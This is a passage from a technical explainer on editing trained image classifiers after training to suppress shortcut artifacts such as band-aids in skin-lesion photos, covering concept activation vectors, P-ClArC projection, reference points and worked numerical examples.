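# Removing shortcut concepts from trained classifiers by projection and unit pruning

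## Shortcut concepts and edits made after training

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to assign new pictures to classes. Training encourages the model to use any feature that helps predict the labels, including features unrelated to the task that happened to accompany one class in the collected data. For example, a watermark or a ruler at the edge of the frame can determine the prediction. Developers who discover such a dependence in a trained model can repair the data and train again, or they can edit the model directly by finding where the unwanted feature appears in its internal numbers and removing it there.

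The standard example comes from ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. Some of the photographs show a colourful band-aid next to the lesion. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that these band-aids occur only in the largest class, melanocytic nevus, which is the ordinary benign mole. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) says more cautiously that they occur "dominantly" beside benign lesions. Either way, the correlation is strong enough that a model trained on the set can treat a band-aid as evidence against cancer.

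Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, had already found the pattern in a related set of ISIC images, where about half of the non-cancerous pictures and none of the cancerous ones had coloured patches. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured its effect on diagnosis. They identified the patches as colour calibration charts, not band-aids. In their download from the ISIC Archive, 8,973 of 19,298 benign images had a patch and none of the 2,506 malignant ones did. They trained VGG16, a widely used image network, and then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, excluding pictures where the patch covered part of the lesion. Sensitivity, the share of malignant images that the model flags as malignant, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same areas with synthetic skin caused no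 comparable drop, so the patch itself caused the fall, not the loss of the skin it hid.

### Artifacts, shortcuts and backdoors

An artifact is a feature of the data that accompanies a class but should not determine the prediction. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on an artifact. The band-aid is the artifact, and "band-aid, therefore benign" is the shortcut.

A network trained on data that contains an artifact does not always learn to rely on it. Anders and colleagues coloured a fifth of the images of one digit in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, trained a network on the altered set, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. Every network scored 98 to 99% on uncoloured digits. When the researchers gave every test digit the artifact's colour, the accuracy of five of the networks dropped below 30%, while the networks trained with coloured 2s or coloured 4s had barely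 learned to rely on the colour.

It is also not always obvious what counts as an artifact. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Stripes are poor evidence for a horse, although they are excellent evidence for a zebra. Someone who knows the task therefore has to decide for each class whether a concept is an artifact.

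Researchers also call this behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse that became famous in the early 1900s for doing arithmetic. Hans answered correctly, but in 1907 it emerged that he was responding to the questioner's body language. Similar behaviour can be just as hard to spot in a trained model. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, studied models that estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side, and because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand. The models used the letter's size to estimate age. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that several research communities study the same failure under different names and mostly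 cite their own members.

A backdoor differs from a shortcut artifact, although the two can look identical in an image. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small grey square, to training images from several classes and changes their labels to a target class. The trigger is the only feature in those images that matches the label, so the model has to learn to let it override all other features. A shortcut artifact gets into the data unintentionally and appears alongside valid evidence for the label. For example, a mole with a band-aid next to it still looks like a mole. The artifact's effect on the model is therefore usually weaker and harder to detect.

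Anders and colleagues tested the difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one copy they put a 3-by-3-pixel grey patch on a quarter of the airplane images. In another they put it on a tenth of all images and relabelled those as airplanes. They then ran an existing backdoor detector, which scores how far each image lies from the rest of its class in the network's internal representation. The detector separated the relabelled images perfectly (area under the curve of 1.0), because a cat labelled "airplane" stands out among airplanes. It did barely better than guessing (0.5) on the first copy, where the patched images were still airplanes and didn't stand out from their class.

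### Where the artifact sits in the network

A neural network computes its output in successive layers, and those between input and output are its hidden layers. For an input $x$, a hidden layer with $m$ units produces a vector of $m$ numbers, $a(x)$, which is the layer's activation. Cutting the network at that layer splits it into two functions,

$$f(x) = \tilde f(a(x)),$$

where $a$ extracts features from the image and $\tilde f$, the model head, turns them into a prediction. A unit is one coordinate of the activation: a neuron or, in a convolutional layer, a channel, which holds one filter's responses across the image.

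Some units respond mainly to one recognisable concept, such as band-aids. Pahde and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on this: several units may carry the same concept, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated ones. A direction is a more flexible description. It is a vector $v$ in the same $m$-dimensional space that mixes many units in fixed proportions, and the product $v^\top a(x)$ measures how strongly the input expresses whatever $v$ stands for. A single unit is the special case in which $v$ has a one in that unit's place and zeros elsewhere.

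Researchers check whether a model uses an artifact in a given image by drawing an attribution heatmap, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the output. Most work on artifact directions uses Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. This method passes the output value back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Artifact relevance is the share of the heatmap that falls on the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues compute it by dividing the sum of the absolute scores in the artifact's region by the sum of the absolute scores in the whole image.

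In their 2023 experiments with a VGG-16 model trained on ISIC 2019, Pahde and colleagues found that 45.5% of the relevance in images with a band-aid fell on the band-aid. This measure works only for artifacts that occupy a distinct region, so it cannot handle one such as a general change in brightness. Anders and colleagues also point to work showing that a model can be manipulated to produce almost any heatmap while its predictions stay the same. A drop in artifact relevance is good evidence of a successful correction only if the predictions change to match.

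### What an edit changes

Pahde and colleagues sort the remedies by how much training they need. Developers can change the data and retrain from scratch, or fine-tune the existing model with an extra penalty for using the artifact. The third option involves no further training. It inserts a small operation $h$ after the chosen hidden layer:

$$f'(x) = \tilde f(h(a(x))).$$

Both methods leave the learned weights before and after $h$ unchanged. In P-ClArC (Projective Class Artifact Compensation), $h$ sets the activation's component along the artifact's direction to its average on clean inputs. In pruning, $h$ holds selected units at zero or another constant. Both methods move activations relative to the model's unchanged decision boundary, so some inputs end up on the other side of it.

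This kind of edit takes little compute, and a developer can make it to a model that would be impractical to retrain. Estimating a direction for the artifact still requires example inputs with and without the artifact, labeled by a person or an automated method.

Anders and colleagues stress that this kind of edit suppresses an artifact rather than unlearning it, although their own section titles and much of the later literature use "unlearning" for both. A related method adds the artifact to images of other classes and continues training, so that the artifact stops being informative and the weights can shift towards better features. P-ClArC leaves the weights unchanged and filters out the artifact, so the model must rely on the other features it has already learned. They conclude that P-ClArC will not improve generalization, and that its value is in giving a fairer estimate of the model's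 performance.

That conclusion seems too strong. If band-aids begin to appear beside melanomas in a clinic, a model that ignores them could well make fewer mistakes there than one that doesn't. But an edit still cannot add knowledge that the model never learned in training. How much this matters depends on what else the model learned, and the skin-cancer experiment gives a rough idea. Nauta and colleagues also painted the patches out of benign test images, which is close to what a perfect edit would achieve. Specificity, the share of benign images that the model correctly calls benign, fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The model had enough other evidence to classify most of these images correctly, but it had relied on the patch for about a fifth of them.

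### Data and measures

Five datasets recur in this work:

- ISIC 2019 contains the skin-lesion photographs, with rulers, skin markers and light reflections as further artifacts besides the band-aids.
- FunnyBirds is a generator of 3D-rendered birds assembled from interchangeable parts, which lets researchers add or remove a background object at will.
- Waterbirds pastes photographs of water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds, with bird and background matching in most of the training images.
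- CelebA consists of celebrity portraits with labelled attributes such as smiling; Delzer and Bender add a watermark that is usually bolder on the smiling faces.
- ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, where Anders and colleagues found watermarks on images of cartons and mannequin heads among the stoles.

Bareeva and colleagues built a backdoor version and a shortcut version of FunnyBirds. In the backdoor version, birds marked with a green box have a false label. A ResNet-18 network trained on it scored 98.8% on clean birds and 12.1% on birds with the box. In the shortcut version, the added objects appear only with one class, and the same architecture scored 93.3% on clean birds and 100% on birds with the objects. The objects always indicated the correct class, so the 100% score is not evidence that the network works properly.

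An ordinary test set has the same weakness, because it usually contains the correlation found in the training data. Researchers therefore compare accuracy on a clean test set, whose images lack the artifact, with accuracy on a poisoned one, where they have added it to every image or to a stated share of them. In practice, they often use the unaltered test set as the clean one. The VGG-16 model that put 45.5% of its relevance on band-aids classified 80.1% of the original ISIC 2019 test images correctly, and 71.5% of those with a band-aid pasted in. Light reflections had a larger effect in the same dataset. When Bareeva and colleagues added them, their VGG-16 model's accuracy fell from 79.5% on clean images to 20.1%.

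Part of a drop like this may be unrelated to a shortcut, because a pasted object can also hide useful detail or be unfamiliar. Nauta and colleagues retrained their network on images with the patches painted out, so it had no patches to learn from. Inserting patches into malignant images still lowered its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. The uncorrected model lost far more sensitivity, but perhaps no correction can fully restore performance on a poisoned set.

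Averages hide a further problem. Delzer and Bender define a group as a combination of class and artifact, so two classes and one artifact make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Here are the four for the original skin-cancer classifier of Nauta and colleagues:

| Group | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 0.999 |
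| Benign, without patch | 0.537 |
| Malignant, without patch | 0.902 |
| Malignant, with patch pasted in | 0.191 |

The original data has no images in the last group, so accuracy on that group was unknown until someone made them. Without this group, the worst-group accuracy would be 0.537, and the most dangerous error would not show up.

An edit is judged by how well it suppresses the artifact and how well it preserves accuracy on clean inputs. Suppression is measured by how far artifact relevance falls and how much accuracy returns on poisoned inputs or in the worst group. Any loss of accuracy on clean inputs is a side effect of the edit. Both measures are needed because either goal is easy to achieve alone. Leaving the model unedited preserves clean accuracy, while holding every unit in the layer at a constant value removes the artifact completely, along with all other information about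 the image.

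## Estimating the artifact's direction in a hidden layer

P-ClArC suppresses an artifact by changing activations along one direction, so someone first has to find that direction. Researchers call it a concept activation vector (CAV). Been Kim and colleagues introduced the term in 2018, in a method for testing how much a network's output depends on a concept such as stripes. Finding a CAV takes four steps:

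1. Collect images with the artifact and comparable images without it.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one hidden layer.
3. Fit a direction that points from the activations without the artifact to those with it.
4. Check that adding the artifact to an image moves its activation in that direction.

Most researchers estimate the artifact's direction by training a classifier, but the resulting direction is often poorly suited to removing the artifact.

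### Filter-CAVs and pattern-CAVs

Let $t_i$ be 1 if image $x_i$ has the artifact and 0 if it doesn't. The usual recipe trains a linear classifier to predict $t_i$ from the activation $a(x_i)$ and takes the classifier's weights as the CAV. The most common choice is a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary so that the gap between the two sets is as wide as possible. Ridge regression is easier to write down:

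$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \left(t_i - w^\top a(x_i) - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the resulting $w$ a filter-CAV. They propose turning the regression round, so that the label predicts the activation of each unit:

$$\min_{h,b}\ \sum_i \left\lVert a(x_i) - t_i h - b \right\rVert^2, \qquad h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a,t]}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

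This $h$ is the pattern-CAV. When the label is yes or no, it equals the mean activation with the artifact minus the mean activation without it. It has no settings to tune, whereas a filter-CAV depends on the penalty strength $\lambda$.

A filter-CAV is a good direction for telling whether the artifact is present. A pattern-CAV estimates what the artifact does to the activations, and that is what an edit has to undo. For ordinary least squares without a penalty, the two are related by

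$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}[a,t],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ tilts the classifier away from directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. The tilt makes the artifact easier to detect, but it depends on whatever else is in the images.

### A two-unit example

Suppose the layer has two units. Unit 1 carries the artifact signal $t$ plus noise $n$, which is anything unrelated to the artifact, such as skin tone. Unit 2 carries only the same noise, so the activation is $(t+n,\ n)$. Adding the artifact changes the activation by $(1, 0)$.

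A classifier that used only unit 1 would make mistakes because of the noise. Subtracting unit 2 cancels the noise and leaves exactly $t$, so the best classifier has weights $(1, -1)$. This classifier makes no mistakes, but its weight vector is 45 degrees away from the direction of the true change.

The error matters once the edit projects that direction out of the activations. Scaled to unit length, the classifier's direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the artifact's shift has the component $(0.5, -0.5)$ along it. Removing this component leaves a shift of $(0.5, 0.5)$, about 71% of the original length. Unit 2, which didn't respond to the artifact before the edit, now shifts by 0.5 when the artifact is present. Projecting out the pattern-CAV $(1, 0)$ removes the shift completely.

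The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the true change, projection leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the shift's length, so even a cosine of 0.9 leaves 44%.

Pahde and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the shared noise lies at an angle $\tau$ and each unit also has private noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Relative to a weight of 1 on unit 1, the weight on unit 2 that cancels the most noise is

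$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}.$$

At 45 degrees with no private noise, this gives $-1$, as in the example. With $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ it gives $-0.5$, because unit 2 then predicts the noise in unit 1 less accurately.

Differences in scale between units also distort the classifier's direction. Suppose an artifact raises two units by 1 each, and the units have independent noise of equal size. The classifier's weights are then equal, and its direction is correct. If the output of unit 1 is multiplied by 10, the artifact's shift becomes $(10, 1)$, but the weight on unit 1 falls to a tenth of its old value because that keeps every prediction the same. The cosine between the weights and the shift drops from 1 to about 0.2. Rescaling the units before training helps. It improved the filter-CAVs that Pahde and colleagues tested on the last convolutional layer of VGG16, though the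 pattern-CAVs still matched the true direction better.

Pattern-CAVs have their own weakness, because a difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of images. In the two-unit example, suppose $n$ is on average 0.5 higher in the images with the artifact. The pattern-CAV becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, while the classifier's weights stay at $(1,-1)$. Projecting out this pattern-CAV leaves 32% of the artifact's shift, still less than with the classifier's weights. However, it also alters unit 2, which the artifact doesn't affect.

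### How well CAVs match the measured change

Researchers don't know the true direction in a real network in advance, but they can measure it for artifacts that can be added to an image. They record the activation before and after adding the artifact, subtract the first from the second, and compute the cosine similarity between this change and the CAV.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, tested CAVs on VGG-16 with three artificial artifacts: a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, extra brightness in hand X-rays, and a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images. They measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and the average change in activations that the artifact caused across all images. Pattern-CAVs, which they call signal-CAVs, scored above 0.9, while CAVs from classifiers stayed below 0.6. Scores for individual images were lower, partly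 because the artifact sometimes has hardly any effect, as when a black timestamp falls on a dark background.

Pahde and colleagues found the same trade-off as in the two-unit example at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on three datasets. Pattern-CAVs aligned better with the measured change than filter-CAVs did, but were worse at separating the two sets of images.

Bareeva and colleagues made the same comparison for the green box in FunnyBirds and for the artifacts in ISIC 2019. They fitted each kind of CAV twice, once to generated pairs of images that differ only in the artifact and once to ordinary dataset images. The table gives each CAV's average cosine similarity with the change measured in individual images.

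| Artifact | Network | Pattern, pairs | Filter, pairs | Pattern, ordinary | Filter, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | ResNet18 | 0.824 | 0.101 | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Green box | VGG16 | 0.779 | 0.132 | 0.345 | 0.119 |
| Green box | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.859 | 0.040 | 0.854 | 0.002 |
| Reflection | ResNet18 | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| Reflection | VGG16 | 0.919 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.430 |
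| Reflection | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.655 | 0.093 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| Band-aid | ResNet18 | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| Band-aid | VGG16 | 0.588 | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.235 |
| Band-aid | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |

The pattern-CAV fitted to pairs has the highest score in every row. Its scores for band-aids are still low, and a better fitting method probably wouldn't raise them much. With paired images, the pattern-CAV is the average of the measured changes. A score of 0.406 is low mostly because a band-aid changes the activations differently from one image to the next, so no single direction can match all the changes well. By the formula above, an image with that cosine keeps about 91% of the artifact's shift after projection, compared with 57% at a cosine of 0.824. The leftover shift may matter less than its length suggests, since it might barely affect the model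 head's output.

Ordinary data made the pattern-CAVs worse in every case. For EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC 2019, they scored −0.077 for band-aids and −0.012 for skin markers, so they were almost at right angles to the measured change and close to useless. The filter-CAVs scored slightly better, at 0.080 and 0.056, but were no more usable.

A better estimate of the artifact's direction usually leads to a better correction. Pahde and colleagues tested this with a method that fine-tunes the model and penalises any sensitivity along the CAV. They trained a VGG16 model on skin images with timestamps on some of the melanomas, which then classified only 28% of timestamped test images correctly. Fine-tuning with an SVM's direction raised this to 36%. The pattern-CAV raised it to 69%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 80%. On X-rays with added brightness, however, a ResNet18 model did better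 with a logistic-regression CAV (74%) than with the pattern-CAV (67%).

### Why classification accuracy is a weak check

Researchers often judge a CAV by how accurately its classifier sorts images it hasn't seen. The two-unit example shows that this accuracy can be perfect even when the direction is wrong, and the same thing happens in practice. Bareeva and colleagues trained SVMs to detect artifacts from activations. Their SVM for the green box in ResNet18 was 94.1% accurate on held-out images, but the filter-CAVs for that artifact had cosines of at most 0.101. Their SVM for skin markers in EfficientNet-B0 was 100% accurate.

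A classifier can also score well by detecting something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well this works, using a ResNet50 network and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, horses and buildings. For each object, they trained a classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without, then ran it on more images without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50. Next, they trained a second classifier using those 50 images as the positive examples, so none of its training images contained the object it was supposed to detect.

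The second classifiers were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the normal ones. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets. Much of the normal classifiers' accuracy therefore seems to come from surroundings, such as the road under a car. One reason is that the layer has far more units than there were training images. A linear classifier could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 objects, and many directions would have worked equally well.

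Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose a harder test that replaces the background of each test image with a random one. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this test. The classifiers' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, and that of pattern-CAVs fell from 80% to 54%.

These results are compatible with the strong alignment scores for pattern-CAVs. A timestamp that a researcher has inserted by computer is correlated with few other features, but cars usually appear with roads, and a difference of means includes the roads. In tests with 10 to 250 images of each kind, adding examples kept improving the classifiers but not the pattern-CAVs, because one car without a road hardly changes an average over a hundred cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend pattern-CAVs when examples are scarce, and suggest that they may suit the removal of biases because they capture everything correlated with the concept. But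 when the concept is an artifact, the correlated features may include some that the task needs.

CAVs trained to match an outline of the object in each image did best on random backgrounds. They were 59% accurate, or 61% with a single weight per channel instead of a separate weight for each position. A single weight per channel also helped ordinary classifiers. Those with separate weights had often learned to detect buildings from the upper corners of the image, probably because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. A single weight per channel makes sense for a band-aid, which can appear anywhere, but perhaps less for a watermark that is always in the same corner.

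Another common check is to compute a heatmap of the pixels that contribute to the product $v^\top a(x)$ and see whether they fall on the artifact. This can expose a CAV that has missed the artifact, but a heatmap in the right place doesn't show that the CAV's direction is accurate. Dreyer and colleagues found that every type of CAV highlighted the timestamp in ImageNet pictures, including those whose directions were very inaccurate.

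### Choosing the example images

The most reliable examples are pairs of images that are identical except for the artifact. A renderer such as FunnyBirds can produce them directly, and changing the pixel values is enough for an artifact such as extra brightness. Pairs take more work to make when the artifact is an object in a photograph. For ISIC 2019, Bareeva and colleagues started with an SVM direction that was too crude for removing the artifact but good enough to locate it, and drew heatmaps of where it responded. They discarded by hand the heatmaps that highlighted something other than the artifact, used the rest to cut the artifacts out of their images, and pasted them onto 1,000 clean images from the classes in which each artifact occurs.

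Pairs also have flaws. The green box sometimes hides the bird's beak, so the measured change includes the loss of the beak. Averaging over 1,000 pairs reduces the problem, but only if the box leaves the beak visible in most of them. A pasted band-aid may also affect the network differently from a real one. Every CAV in the table above is measured against pasted artifacts, which favours the CAVs fitted to such images and may make those from ordinary data look somewhat worse than they are.

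If only natural examples are available, the images without the artifact should come from the same class as those with it. Otherwise the direction will also contain the difference between the classes. Bareeva and colleagues apparently didn't match classes when they fitted CAVs to ordinary data, which might explain part of the poor result for EfficientNet-B0.

Matching the class isn't enough to isolate an artifact that is poorly defined or always appears with the same other feature. Anders and colleagues found rounded picture corners on a few of ImageNet's images of stoles. If all of those pictures showed the same blue stole, the labels could not be used to determine whether the direction should represent the corners or the garment, and removing it could damage the model's ability to recognise stoles. Rounding the corners of other pictures would separate the two. Anders and colleagues also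 fine-tuned the model against the CAV for a coloured pattern in the ocarina class, but the relevance on the pattern did not fall as it should have. They suspect either that the pattern varied too much between images or that their examples didn't describe it precisely enough.

### Choosing the layer

Early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and later layers to more abstract ones, so a simple artifact should be easiest to isolate in an early layer and a complex one in a later layer. Anders and colleagues looked for this pattern in VGG16 by grouping the images of a class by their relevance scores at different layers and measuring how clearly the groups separated. For laptops, the separation was clearest at the input, where one group consisted of the same computer-drawn laptop lid with different designs printed on it. Mountain bikes also separated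 best at the input, because some of the photographs had a grey border and a watermark. For swimming trunks, the separation was clearest at the fourth layer, where one group showed men's bare upper bodies.

They then fine-tuned the model to ignore particular CAVs and compared doing this at the input, layer 4 and layer 10. Correction worked best at the input for the jigsaw pattern printed over some pictures, and at layer 10 for the mannequin heads that appear with stoles. This supports the rule, but only weakly for projection, because the correction involved retraining. The test also added the CAV itself to the activations instead of adding the artifact to the images, so a high score shows that the model ignores the CAV, whether or not the CAV represents the artifact.

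Most work on these edits uses one of the last convolutional layers. That is reasonable for an object like a band-aid, but the accuracy of the CAV's classifier is a poor reason to choose a late layer, because accuracy tends to rise towards the output even where the direction gets worse. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues checked whether moving activations along a "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds. It did at most layers, but the effect nearly vanished at several late ones. When the artifact can be added to images, it is safer to compare the cosine similarity at several layers.

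## Projecting the artifact's direction out of the activations

P-ClArC gives every input the same activation along the artifact's direction. The model head then gets no information from that direction, so it can't use an artifact encoded only there. Anders and colleagues, who introduced the method, used an SVM's weights as the direction, but later work mostly uses pattern-CAVs.

### Deriving the edit

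Let $a$ be the activation of one input, $v$ the artifact's CAV scaled to length 1, and $z$ the average activation of clean inputs. P-ClArC replaces $a$ with the nearest vector $p$ that extends exactly as far along $v$ as the clean average does:

$$\min_p\ \tfrac12\lVert p-a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v^\top(p-z)=0.$$

Bareeva and colleagues solve a general version of this problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard tool for minimising something under a constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p=a-\lambda v$, so the edit moves the activation only along $v$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\lambda=v^\top(a-z)$, because $v^\top v=1$. The edited activation is therefore

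$$h(a)=a-vv^\top(a-z).$$

The projection leaves an activation unchanged if it already matches the clean average along $v$, and shifts it a lot if the artifact signal is strong. The component orthogonal to $v$ does not change. The formula assumes that $v$ has length 1, so with a CAV of length 2 it would subtract four times the correct amount.

Dreyer and colleagues describe the same edit as adding the CAV with a strength that depends on the input, here $v^\top(z-a)$. They point out that such an edit cannot be limited to one class, so suppressing the hurdles' stripes for the horse class would also suppress stripes for the zebra class.

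### A worked example

Suppose the layer has two units. Unit 1 responds to the artifact and unit 2 to valid evidence. The model head has weights $w=(0.8, 1)$ and bias 0, so the logit, which is the score before conversion to a probability, is $0.8a_1+a_2$. The model predicts the positive class when the logit is above zero. The CAV is $v=(1,0)$ and the clean average is $z=(0,0)$.

A negative input with the artifact has the activation $(3,-1)$. Its logit is $0.8\times 3-1=1.4$, so the model wrongly predicts the positive class. Projecting out $v$ changes the activation to $(0,-1)$ and the logit to $-1$, so the model now correctly predicts the negative class. A clean positive input with activation $(0,1)$ has no component along $v$, so its logit stays at 1.

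With a linear head, the edit changes the logit of any input by

$$-(w^\top v)\,v^\top(a-z).$$

The change in the logit is the model's reliance on the direction (0.8 here) multiplied by the input's distance from the clean average along that direction (3 for the artifact input). If either number is zero, the logit stays the same.

### Choosing the reference point

Anders and colleagues call $z$ the reference point and compute it by averaging clean inputs from the class that contains the artifact. The choice of $z$ affects the result only through the number $v^\top z$.

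This number was zero in the example, but it rarely is in a real network. Many layers end with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so clean images have positive activations in many units. These usually add up to a nonzero value along $v$.

For example, suppose clean inputs have a value of 2 on unit 1 instead of 0, and the bias is $-1.6$, which cancels the extra $0.8\times 2$. The unedited model makes the same predictions as before. The table shows the logits after setting unit 1 to different values.

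| Value set on unit 1 | Clean positive input (2, 1) | Negative input with artifact (5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 (clean average) | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| 5 (artifact average) | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Setting unit 1 to zero turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, because the bias of $-1.6$ works only for inputs with a value near 2. Using the artifact average instead makes the model treat every input as if it had the artifact. Augmentative ClArC, a related method, does use the artifact average, but it continues training so the later layers can adapt.

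Delzer and Bender explain that the clean average needs no further training when the artifact occurs in only one class, because the model's decision boundary already gives the same predictions on clean inputs as the ideal boundary. When the artifact occurs in several classes in different proportions, the predictions may differ, and fine-tuning the later layers may help. The earlier layers have to stay frozen, because training them further could change the artifact's direction so that the CAV no longer matches it.

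Anders and colleagues also consider using the average of all inputs in the artifact's class, with and without the artifact, as the reference point. In their two-dimensional demonstration, the artifact had tilted the boundary during training, leaving the boundary too close to the clean inputs of that class. This average moves the boundary back towards the middle, but it also changes the outputs for clean inputs, which the clean average is meant to preserve.

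Researchers who switch off parts of a network to study them must also choose a replacement value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting channels to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their training-set mean. Zero may not be the better choice for P-ClArC, because a ReLU unit is often at zero anyway, whereas a direction that mixes many units has no natural "off" value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead starts from the mean and searches for the constant that does the least damage. P-ClArC needs only one such number per artifact, so tuning it on clean images would take little compute.

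### Folding the edit into the next layer

Developers can insert $h$ as an extra layer. If the next operation is linear, with weights $w$ and bias $b$, they can also build the edit into it:

$$w'=(I-vv^\top)w,\qquad b'=b+w^\top v\,v^\top z.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. In both versions of the example, the result is $w'=(0,1)$ and $b'=0$. The artifact's unit now has zero weight, and in the second version the new bias is $-1.6+0.8\times 2=0$. A layer with several outputs needs the same change to each output's weights and bias. The folded model's parameters differ from the original's, but it makes the same predictions as a model with the extra layer and takes no additional computation to run.

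Folding isn't always possible. If a nonlinear function such as ReLU comes directly after the edit, the edit has to remain a separate layer. The same applies in a convolutional network if the CAV has a separate weight for each image position, because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere. In a ResNet, a block's output also bypasses the next layers through a skip connection, so folding the edit into the next convolution alone would leave the artifact on that bypass.

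### Removing several artifacts at once

Skin-lesion images can contain band-aids, rulers and reflections, each with its own CAV. Projecting out the CAVs one after another works only if they are at right angles to each other. Otherwise, removing one can put back part of another.

In an example with three units and a clean average of zero, the CAVs $v_1=(1,0,0)$ and $v_2=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ are 45 degrees apart. Projecting $v_1$ out of the activation $(3,1,2)$ gives $(0,1,2)$. Projecting out $v_2$ then gives $(-0.5,0.5,2)$, which again has a component of $-0.5$ along $v_1$. Repeating both steps halves this component each time but never removes it entirely. Projecting out $v_2$ first and then $v_1$ gives $(0,-1,2)$ instead.

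Bareeva and colleagues avoid this by imposing all the constraints together. They put the CAVs side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and obtain

$$h(a)=a-V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a-z).$$

The reference point $z$ is now the average over inputs that have none of the artifacts. The matrix $V^\top V$ contains the overlaps between the CAVs, and its inverse prevents the edit from subtracting shared parts twice. In the example, the formula gives $(0,0,2)$. Subtracting both components at once without the inverse would give $(-2,-1,2)$.

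If the CAVs are at right angles and have length 1, $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to separate projections. If one CAV is an exact linear combination of the others, the inverse doesn't exist, and the redundant CAV must be dropped. Two nearly identical CAVs are also risky, because the edit also removes the small difference between them, which may be mostly estimation error.

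### What the method assumes

Bareeva and colleagues state two assumptions behind P-ClArC:

- Adding the artifact to an input increases its activation along $v$.
- The network represents all other concepts at right angles to $v$, so clean inputs do not vary along it.

The edit removes only the part of the artifact's effect that lies along $v$. It also erases any variation along $v$ in clean inputs, including variation that the task needs. Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that all other concepts lie at right angles to $v$. Bareeva and colleagues tested this assumption on clean images and found considerable variation along the CAVs, which helps explain why the edit can lower accuracy on clean inputs.

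The assumption is easier to satisfy in a network built for it. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, trained on colours. The training tied red to one of the network's four internal dimensions. Projecting out that dimension made the network reconstruct red as dark grey, while the reconstruction error for lime and purple stayed at 0.000. The edit set the red component to zero instead of to a clean average. It also moved activations off the sphere on which they normally lie, so the later layers received unusual inputs. With P-ClArC, by contrast, the developer has to estimate the direction after training, and nothing in the original training kept other concepts away from it.

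### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues first tested P-ClArC on their coloured MNIST digits. They projected out the colour's direction either at the input or after the first convolutional layer. They then coloured none, half or all of the test images and averaged the results over the ten versions of the dataset.

The edited networks did better than the originals on the coloured test sets, and their advantage grew with the share of coloured images. Their accuracy still fell somewhat as that share rose, and it varied a lot between datasets. One likely reason is that each CAV came from images of a single digit, and the direction that separates blue zeros from white zeros may not separate blue sevens from white sevens as well.

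As a control, the researchers replaced the CAVs with random vectors. The edited networks then did much worse than the originals in every case, even without coloured images, which rules out that any projection would have helped. The size of the drop is surprising because a coloured MNIST image has 2,352 input values, and a random vector of length 1 in a space that large usually overlaps very little with any one image. Removing it should do almost nothing. The way the researchers generated or scaled the random vectors may have contributed to the damage, so the control doesn't show that the real CAVs were especially harmless.

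This test is still more informative than the ones that followed, because the researchers themselves added the artifact to the images. The edit had to remove the colour's actual effect on the activations, whether or not the CAV represented that effect correctly.

### Adding the CAV to the activations

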